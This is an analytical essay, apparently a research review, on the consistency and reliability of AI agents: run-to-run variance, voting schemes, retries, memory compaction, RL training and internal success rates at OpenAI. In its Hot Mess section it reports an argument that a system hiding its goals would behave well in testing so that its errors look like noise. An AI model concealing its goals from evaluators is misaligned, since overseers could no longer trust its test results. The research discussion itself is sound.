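A weak agent can score about as well on consistency and robustness as a much more capable one. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of runs on the airline tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2 succeeded three times as often, but its consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.80. Haiku's robustness score of 0.98 was higher than GPT-5.2's, because an agent that fails most tasks under normal conditions has few successes to lose when someone rewords the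 instructions.

The dashboard's figures can be adjusted for the success rate, p. Outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the observed within-task variance, and multiplying that variance by 5/4 corrects for having only five runs. Dividing the result by the total variance, p(1 − p), gives the share that comes from differences between runs of the same task. This share would be 0% for agent A, which always solves the same half of its tasks, and 100% for agent B, which has an even chance on every task.

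| Success rate | Number of agents | Outcome consistency | Run-to-run share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.69–0.80 | 45–48% |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.55–0.73 | 34–56% |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.69–0.71 | 41–44% |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 | 24–36% |

Outcome consistency dips in the middle, as the success rate alone would predict. The share in the last column is more informative. The four most accurate agents have some of the lowest shares on the dashboard, and their shares would be higher if something particular to capable agents made them erratic. For the airline tasks alone, the share is about 46% for Claude 3 Haiku and 26% for GPT-5.2. By this measure, GPT-5.2 is much closer to agent A.

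This calculation ranks agents by accuracy, not size, and 15 agents is a small sample that mixes model families and generations. It doesn't rule out that a small model is more consistent than a larger one from the same family. Reasoning models may also have varied more because they ran at their default settings, while the team set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it.

Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, consistency mostly moved in one direction as tasks got harder, rising for some models and falling for others, rather than dipping at the medium level. An agent should be most erratic on tasks where it succeeds about half the time, so this pattern would be expected if each model's three success rates were all on the same side of 50%. For example, a model that drops from 90% to 55% as tasks get harder becomes less consistent, while one that drops from 45% to 10% becomes more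 consistent.

### Is reliability just capability by another name?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs testing even if a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They say that current agents are far from perfect, and they expect this to last because researchers keep building harder tests. They also compare reliability to fairness. A classifier that makes no errors is also perfectly fair, but nobody concludes from this that fairness needs no testing.

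Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly, but greater capability can make an agent more consistent even before it is perfect. At 95% success on a task, run-to-run variance is about a fifth of its maximum, and at 99% it is about a twenty-fifth.

They also address the complaint that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be useless, and training may need some variety so that a model can discover better strategies. They say users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. That seems fair, though it also means we shouldn't rely much on a single ranking of agents by reliability.

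### The variance amplification factor

Khanal and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim. They wrote 396 tasks, divided evenly among software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were also divided evenly into four lengths, based on how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

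Khanal and colleagues define a "variance amplification factor" as the variance on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter groups. In the simpler scaffold, it was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four best models and at most 1.26 for the other six. They explain that capable models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on long tasks, while weak models reliably fail. They therefore advise companies to choose models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high amplification factor.

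But the factor measures variance between tasks, not between repeats of the same task, and the published success rates are enough to reproduce it almost exactly. The last column below is p(1 − p) for the longer tasks divided by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones, where p is the success rate.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from success rates alone |
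|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
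| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All ten calculated values fall within the study's 95% intervals. The match would be exact if variance across tasks made up the same share of total variance for short and long tasks, and the small discrepancies suggest that the shares are nearly equal. So the factor contains almost no information beyond the two success rates.

The advice to prefer a high factor is therefore unsound. If MiniMax M2.5 kept its 93.9% success rate on the longer tasks, it would be a better model, but its factor would drop from 2.60 to about 1, below that of Qwen3 32B. If it were much worse, succeeding on only half of the longer tasks, its factor would rise to about 4.4. The four best models have high factors because their success rates start near 94% and fall towards 50%, where the variance is greatest. The weakest models start below 50% and fall further, which reduces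 their variance.

The study's plain success rates are more useful. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did almost equally well on the shortest tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on the longest, Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%. GLM-4.5 Air matched the best models on the shortest tasks but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while the other three stayed at about 80% or above. Which model is more capable can depend on task length, so a buyer who looks only at short tests could pick the wrong one.

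### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

If errors are independent, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Khanal and colleagues report that success falls faster than this for most models, and take it as evidence that one mistake leads to others. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of tasks twice as long, compared with an expected 28.6%.

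Applying the same method to all ten models gives a different result. As in the paper's examples, the calculation assumes that each group of tasks is twice as long as the one before.

| Task length | Average success predicted from the shortest tasks | Actual average | Models that beat the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–30 minutes | 62% | 59.8% | 4 of 10 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 46% | 50.5% | 8 of 10 |
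| Over 2 hours | 29% | 52.1% | 10 of 10 |

Success falls slightly faster than predicted at first, then more slowly than predicted, and then stops falling. Each group takes humans more than twice as long as the one before, so a prediction that accounted for this would be lower, and even more models would exceed it.

The flat end probably reflects the choice of tasks. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Partial credit for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, but for document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An average over both kinds can't show much about how errors build up.

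A faster-than-geometric decline also wouldn't be good evidence that errors snowball, because for the same average number of mistakes, snowballing leaves more runs with none. Khanal and colleagues also point out that runs failed before finishing the first subtask more often on long tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, this happened in 25% of runs on the longest tasks and 1% on the shortest. They read this as a sign that early errors persist. A simpler explanation is that the long tasks are harder from the beginning, which is the problem Zhao found with assuming that a long task starts like a short one.

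### Do the best models derail most often?

Khanal and colleagues also looked for derailments and found the most among strong models. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 derailed in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, compared with 0% to 4% for the other eight models. They suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models follow simple routines that make no progress.

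Even on these figures, capability can't fully explain how often an agent derails. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 both succeeded on 79.8% of the longest tasks, but Kimi K2.5 derailed in only 4% of runs.

The bigger problem is how the study detects a derailment. It measures how mixed the agent's recent tool calls are by calculating their entropy. With a window of five calls, entropy is zero if all five use the same tool and about 2.3 bits if all five use different ones. The study counts a derailment when entropy rises above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools.

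An agent fixing the login bug might list the files in a folder, read one, edit it, run the tests and read the file again. Those five calls use four different tools and have an entropy of 1.92 bits, so the measure would count this sensible sequence as a derailment if the calls before it were less varied. An agent that keeps rewording the same failed web search has an entropy of zero and would never be counted, although the measure is meant to detect looping, among other behaviors. The measure would also miss most of the derailments in Vending-Bench, where agents declared the business closed or stopped calling tools.

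So the 19% may mostly reflect how many different tools DeepSeek V3 uses. That would fit the idea that stronger models make more elaborate plans, but it doesn't show that those plans collapse more often.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI systems, if they fail, will do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a "hot mess". They divide a model's error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

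For a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, measuring error by squared distance, the split works out as:

error = 1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the run-to-run variance. Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence on a single task equals the success rate. By this measure, the model that succeeds 99% of the time would be the most incoherent of the six at the start of this section.

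Over many tasks, this measure is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of 1 − p. It is the chance that a new run will succeed where one has just failed. That chance is 0% for agent A, which never succeeds on a task it has failed, and 50% for agent B. A high value means that a second try would fix most failures, so it isn't necessarily bad.

In Princeton's data, whether more accurate agents appear more variable depends on the measure. On the dashboard, error-incoherence is 8–13% for the three least accurate agents and 19–28% for the four most accurate, but the most accurate agents are also the most consistent from run to run.

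Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were more incoherent on questions that made them reason longer or take more actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included two sets of multiple-choice questions, software issues and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, the team divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent.

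The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. On a set of science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes showed nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, which suggests that reasoning length affects incoherence more than model size does.

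Two other experiments showed a clearer rise. In one, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function, and bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. In the other, one group of people rated the intelligence of AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations, and another group rated their coherence. Those rated more intelligent were rated less coherent.

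### Criticisms of the Hot Mess study

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper came out, objects mainly to the word "incoherence". By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, yet it would hardly ever do anything wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. One of the study's authors replied that the term had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team revised its blog post, and the latest version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

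RobertM also argues that the results by model size are, on balance, evidence against the headline. For Google's Gemma3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied under the post that incoherence clearly rises with size in two of the three main comparisons, and that larger models don't consistently become less incoherent. But those two comparisons, the survey and the imitation experiment, don't measure language models doing useful work, so the mixed results on real questions should be given more weight when judging agents.

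The result on task difficulty doesn't seem trivial, although a commenter on the post called it that because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. If an agent's success rate on every task fell from 90% to 50%, its error-incoherence would also fall from 90% to 50%. Error-incoherence can rise with difficulty only if the mix of errors also changes, so that a smaller share comes from tasks the agent always gets wrong.

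*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) makes a better point about the comparison within questions. It suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This explanation is hard to rule out for multiple-choice questions. It explains less about the software issues, where there are no options to choose from and the longer half of the runs was also more incoherent.

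The dispute about safety is harder to settle with these data. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in error to predict better than thought experiments how very capable systems will fail. RobertM replies that a system hiding its goals would behave well during testing, so its measured errors would look like harmless noise. The study's tasks have known correct answers, so its results are more directly relevant to reliability than to hidden goals.

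### Users move on to harder tasks

The studies mostly test different models on the same tasks, but in practice people give better agents harder tasks. The next table shows a hypothetical upgrade, with the agent's success rate on one typical task of each kind.

| Task | Old agent | New agent | Old run-to-run variance | New run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a simple bug | 80% | 98% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
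| Add a small feature | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Redesign the login system | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

If a team keeps giving the new agent simple bugs, the results will be far more consistent than the old agent's. If the team moves from simple bugs to small features, the results will vary as much as before, because the variance is 0.16 in both cases. If it moves straight to redesigning the login system, the results will vary more than the old agent's did on simple bugs, even though the new agent is better at every task.

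This could explain why users still find agents erratic even as the agents' scores rise. It also affects researchers, who replace tests once models pass most of the tasks. A harder test, such as the banking tasks that Sierra added to τ-bench, can bring success rates back towards 50%, where the variance is highest.

The figures in the table are upper limits for a whole category of work. METR's repeated runs show that an agent always completes many of the tasks near the limit of its ability and always fails many others. A team with a varied list of redesign projects would therefore see less disagreement between repeat runs of the same project than the 0.25 suggests, and more difference between projects.

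### What remains after the success rate

Several explanations for extra variability among capable agents don't depend on the success rate, and the evidence for them is uneven.

If stronger models generally have more solution paths available, more accurate agents should take their actions in a less consistent order. Princeton's dashboard data, which allow only a rough test, show no sign of this. The four most accurate agents average 0.72 for consistency of order, and the five least accurate average 0.69. The most accurate agent has one of the lowest scores, 0.63, but the least accurate has the lowest, 0.58. Different solution paths may still explain why some large models vary more than smaller models from the same family, but nobody has shown this, and different paths can lead to equally good results.

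There is somewhat better evidence that more ambitious plans make results more variable, mainly in cost. On GAIA's harder questions, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions than on easy ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "try harder" strategy. Most models' costs also became less predictable as the questions got harder. An agent that persists may finish quickly or go on for a long time, so its cost is harder to predict than the low cost of an agent that gives up early.

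Hägele and colleagues' comparison of long and short attempts at the same question gives the best evidence for an effect beyond the success rate, because the long attempts were more incoherent even though accuracy was about equal in the two groups. Capable agents take on work that requires more reasoning and more actions, so they could become more variable through length, even if model size itself adds nothing. But the long attempts in that comparison ran long on their own. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning that models were allowed, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign of the model's uncertainty about what to do, and cutting it short wouldn't necessarily make the answer more dependable.

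## What makes agents more consistent?

### Voting on small steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 1,000-step task in only 0.004% of its runs if every mistake is fatal. Running the whole task three times and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because nearly every run would be wrong. It works far better to vote on each step before starting the next. A majority of three independent votes is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

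3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. With five votes per step it is 99%.

Voting makes the most likely answer win more often, whether or not it is right. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 35%.

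### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). On their own, the leading models of 2025 could reliably solve the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

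Their system, MAKER, sends a model a separate request for every move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. Because no request includes the earlier history, the prompts don't grow, and a model can't pick up a pattern of mistakes from its own past answers.

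For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If a model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that makes one error in 1,000 moves, roughly the error rate of the model in the experiment.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
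|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes and solved the puzzle without an error. One run is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, but the number of undecided moves fell from round to round, as the theory predicts.

The run took at least 3.1 million requests, three per move. Longer tasks cost only slightly more per step, because requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a task about 1,000 times as long feasible at the same risk. The total cost therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, where s is the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. They calculated that reasoning models with higher prices per token would have cost more overall, even without making any mistakes. A cheaper reasoning model,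 gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, but they found its hosting service less dependable.

Their formulas also show why the steps have to be small. If each request covered 10,000 moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

MAKER also filters out any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. The filter removed some of these shared errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

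### Tasks without a list of steps

Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER the strategy and defined each step in advance, so the experiment tested only whether models can carry out a known plan. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle.

An agent fixing a login bug can't list its steps beforehand, because the file it should read next depends on what its last search found. A short prompt may also leave out something the agent needs, whereas the position of the disks contains everything relevant to the next move. Counting votes is harder too, because two correct edits to the same code may differ in wording. Another model would have to judge whether they are equivalent, and it could make mistakes.

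Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which agents also vote on how to divide the task. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication is far from open-ended work.

### Errors that all the voters share

Voting can fail even on puzzles with known steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. As in MAKER, each request covered one move, the prompt contained the strategy, and an answer had to lead by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on puzzles of more than 143 moves, far fewer than MAKER's million.

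The model was almost never wrong on most moves, but in puzzles of 168 moves or more, it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes on those moves only makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and nothing later corrects the mistake because each request includes only the current position.

Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes on a single move disagree. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may notice. This let o4-mini solve puzzles of up to 195 moves. The system accepts unanimous answers without looking ahead, so this method can't help when all the votes agree on a mistake.

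Weaker correlations between errors also limit what voting can do. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if votes have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them are worth no more than about ten independent ones. Using different models might help, because Pushkin and Abbé found that different models largely struggled with different moves. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found correlated errors between different models too, with signs of shared weaknesses on factual questions.

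The gain from voting also has a general limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that if every vote is either right or wrong, even unlimited voting changes average accuracy by at most twice the run-to-run variance. Agent A, which always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, would gain nothing. With enough votes, most agents become like A, giving the same answer to a question every time, even when it is wrong.

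### Retries with a checker

With a reliable test, a developer can discard bad attempts instead of outvoting them, which works even when most attempts fail. If the agent starts over after each failed test, up to k attempts in total, the agent and test together have a pass@1 equal to the agent's pass@k. For example, an agent that fixes the login bug in 70% of its runs succeeds 97% of the time when allowed three attempts.

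They also make results more consistent. For agent B, which has a 50% chance of success on every task, a perfect test and up to five attempts each time would raise pass^8 from 0.4% to 78%. Agent A's pass^8 would stay at 50%.

Testing intermediate results is better still. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long jobs into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on the longest tasks, towards 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. Splitting helps when there is a test after each piece, because all the pieces have to succeed. If a job has four pieces and each succeeds 92.9% of the time, the agent finishes only 74% of jobs, fewer than the 79.8% it finishes without splitting. With a test and one retry per piece, it would finish 98%, compared with 96% if it could only retry the whole job once.

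All these figures are based on a perfect checker. The next table shows an agent with a 30% success rate and a checker that accepts all correct work but also one in ten wrong results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct result, perfect checker | Correct result, faulty checker | Wrong result accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% |
| 3 | 66% | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 19% |

More attempts produce more correct results, but also more wrong ones that the checker accepts. The risk is greatest on tasks the agent can never complete, where the same checker will accept a wrong result within ten attempts 65% of the time. The table treats the checker's mistakes as random, although a real test may miss the same defect every time. Rejecting correct work is usually less harmful because it mostly wastes attempts.

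*DIANOIA* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that the quality of the check limits how well any system can choose between answers. It distinguishes complete tests, partial checks and tasks with no outside check. Retries also require a clean restart, which a developer can arrange for code but not for a payment already sent.

### Clearer instructions

Retrying is a poor way to fix a misunderstanding, because an agent that misread the instructions once may misread them again. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared retries with clearer instructions in their study of agents that operate desktop software. In one condition, the agent had up to five retries and learned only that it had failed. In another, a simulated user also told it what was wrong. The table shows pass^3.

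| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions, no retries | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than up to six with unclear ones, and was presumably much cheaper. Kimi gained little from clearer instructions but a lot from explanations after a failure. It may need feedback on which detail it got wrong, even when the instructions already cover that detail.

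Retries without an explanation raised GPT-5's average success rate only from 57.6% to 64.5%, even though it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten separate runs.

These gains are probably close to the most that clarification could achieve, because both the clarified instructions and the simulated user's explanations drew on information about how the test judges results. A real user may not notice a failure or know exactly what caused it. But users often leave out details they know, such as where a chart should go, and could supply them with little effort.

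### Notes and summaries

Giving agents a notepad as a memory aid didn't help them on long tasks in a study by Khanal and colleagues. The agents could save notes, which the software inserted into the prompt at every step. On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, none of the ten models earned more partial credit with the notepad. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B's fell from 0.71 to 0.58.

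Khanal and colleagues explain that writing notes uses steps and that a growing notepad takes up space in the prompt. The notes were largely redundant because the prompt still included the run's history. A notepad is more likely to help when the agent would otherwise lose information. The result concerns average partial credit, so it doesn't show whether notes affected how consistent repeated runs were.

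Many agents now work on tasks whose full history doesn't fit in the prompt. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a coding model that used an average of 8 million tokens per problem. The usual solution is compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. According to *Slipstream* (2026), this has become routine in long runs.

A poor summary can make an agent less efficient. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a wrong length setting caused 98.3% of full summaries to fail. The agents had only a fragment of their history left, so they repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Good summaries can make agents more successful. *CompactionRL* (2026) compared summarizers on real software issues and found that the best one raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%. *CompactionRL* also trains agents to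 write their own summaries as part of learning the task.

The timing of summaries also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* argues that agents spend many steps working with outdated or wrong information if they wait until the prompt is nearly full to summarize it, and that agents that summarize at fixed intervals may do so mid-subtask and lose information they still need.

How much an agent loses when its history is compacted depends on where it keeps its progress. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, compacted their history at various points and had agents finish the tasks. When compaction came later in a run, results got worse for web research but better for coding. One likely reason is that a coding agent's work is saved in the files, while a research agent's evidence may exist only in its prompt.

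Shortening an agent's history doesn't by itself make it more reliable. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on simple artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and 50% with a shortened one. Mittal concludes that failures come from the number of steps rather than the length of the prompt. But the shortened history also left out some of the model's own earlier work, so the experiment may mainly show the effect of losing useful information.

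Newer methods try to keep more of that information. *REMORY* (2026) adds a trained memory network alongside the written summary. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash did better on long tasks with this network and repeated fewer tool outputs. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a separate memory agent that has to learn when not to send a reminder, because unnecessary reminders can do harm. These methods are mostly meant to raise the average success rate, and better memory wouldn't remove the differences that arise between runs in the first few steps.

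### What reinforcement learning does to consistency

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns only from tasks where its results are inconsistent, with some attempts succeeding and others failing. This training should therefore raise pass@1 towards pass@k.

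Better training can also make an agent more consistent than its success rate alone would suggest. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a variant that uses copies of the software environment to reward individual steps. Each trained agent attempted 500 software issues eight times. The last column is calculated from the published results, since run-to-run variance equals pass@2 minus pass@1.

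| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | All eight runs succeed | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.9% | 53.8% | 18.7% | 0.075 |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 41.2% | 57.7% | 23.9% | 0.069 |

The variance fell slightly, even though the success rate moved closer to 50%, which normally raises variance. The effect is small, and even the better agent succeeded every time on fewer than half of the issues it solved at least once.

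Other kinds of training leave a similar gap. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a model on examples of customer service work. The model succeeded in 81.6% of single runs on τ²-bench's shop tasks, but its pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all four runs of a task, was 56.1%.

### Does training add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model's pass@k at a large k is a ceiling on what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is the case for mathematical reasoning, where the original and trained models solve about the same share of problems if they get enough attempts.

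Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether this also holds for agents. They trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each test question. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director, the trained model solved 81 of 100 at least once and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original had solved.

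That is weak evidence of new ability. On math problems, which weren't part of the training, each model solved three that the other didn't, so differences of this size can arise by chance. Adding a second set of search questions brings the total to ten gained and two lost, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But a model that fails a question 64 times may still be able to solve it. If it has a 1% chance per attempt, it will fail all 64 about half the time.

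Training also didn't noticeably raise the agent's single-attempt success rate on these questions, so it became no more reliable in ordinary use. By contrast, training a model to imitate expert examples for the same 200 questions reduced the number it could solve from 77 to 73.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that training gave a larger advantage on tasks with many turns. Their trained models outperformed the originals however many attempts both had. This didn't come from better individual steps. When both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in only 47% of cases on coding tasks and 43% in a grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%, and the trained model completed the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the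 original.

On this evidence, training helps agents largely by making them better at recovering from mistakes, and recovery takes extra steps. When Zhu and colleagues tightly limited the number of turns, the trained models' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. A company that sets a low limit to save money could lose the benefit. Zhu and colleagues suggest varying the limit during training, which improved results across different limits in their tests. They also warn that a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent takes more care with each action, which matters when an action can't be undone.

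Their analysis may partly resolve the dispute. The original model was reasonably likely to take most of the trained model's individual actions, but far less likely to produce the whole sequence. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model has a 50% chance of choosing each one, it will produce the full solution about once in a million attempts. If training then makes that solution common, it is largely a matter of definition whether the model has gained an ability or become reliable at one it already had. In practice, pass@k from a limited number of attempts isn't a ceiling on performance after training, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits that performance.

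### Training for repeated success

Standard reinforcement learning aims to raise the average success rate, pass@1. Some methods instead aim to raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes this as minimizing the average of (1 − p)^k across problems, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Training for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, would mean maximizing the average of p^k. Khanal and colleagues listed this as future work in March 2026, and the training studies described here use repeated success only to evaluate agents.

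Optimizing for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, gives the most weight to tasks the agent already completes most reliably. Optimizing for pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, gives the most weight to tasks it completes least often. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass^k by k·p^(k−1) times as much, and pass@k by k·(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much.

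| Success rate on the task | Weight when training for pass@1 | Weight for pass@4 | Weight for pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.004 | 2.9 |

Training for pass@4 concentrates on tasks the agent rarely solves and almost ignores those it nearly always solves. This can lower the success rate on a single attempt, a problem that *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) investigates. Training for pass^4 would favor tasks the agent already solves reliably, raising a 90% success rate to 99% while neglecting tasks it has barely begun to solve. That could suit an airline whose agent handles the same few requests, but it would be a poor way to teach an agent new tasks. A developer who wanted an agent to learn new tasks and also perform them consistently would probably have to train for pass@1 first and pass^k later.

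## Do reliability figures from tests hold in real work?

A test has a fixed set of tasks and a way to score them. At work, people decide which jobs to give an agent, often describe them loosely, and may disagree about whether the result is good enough. The most detailed public figures on agents in real work come from AI companies, which track how their own researchers use the agents.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

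OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. The success rates below are from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. The last two columns are rough estimates from drawing METR's log-logistic curve through each month's two success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

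| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tests. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they rely on extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

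Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. According to a TechRadar article on the same report (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. A researcher who knew only the 46% average would underestimate agents on training-run checks and trust them too much with complex inference code.

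### How OpenAI judged success

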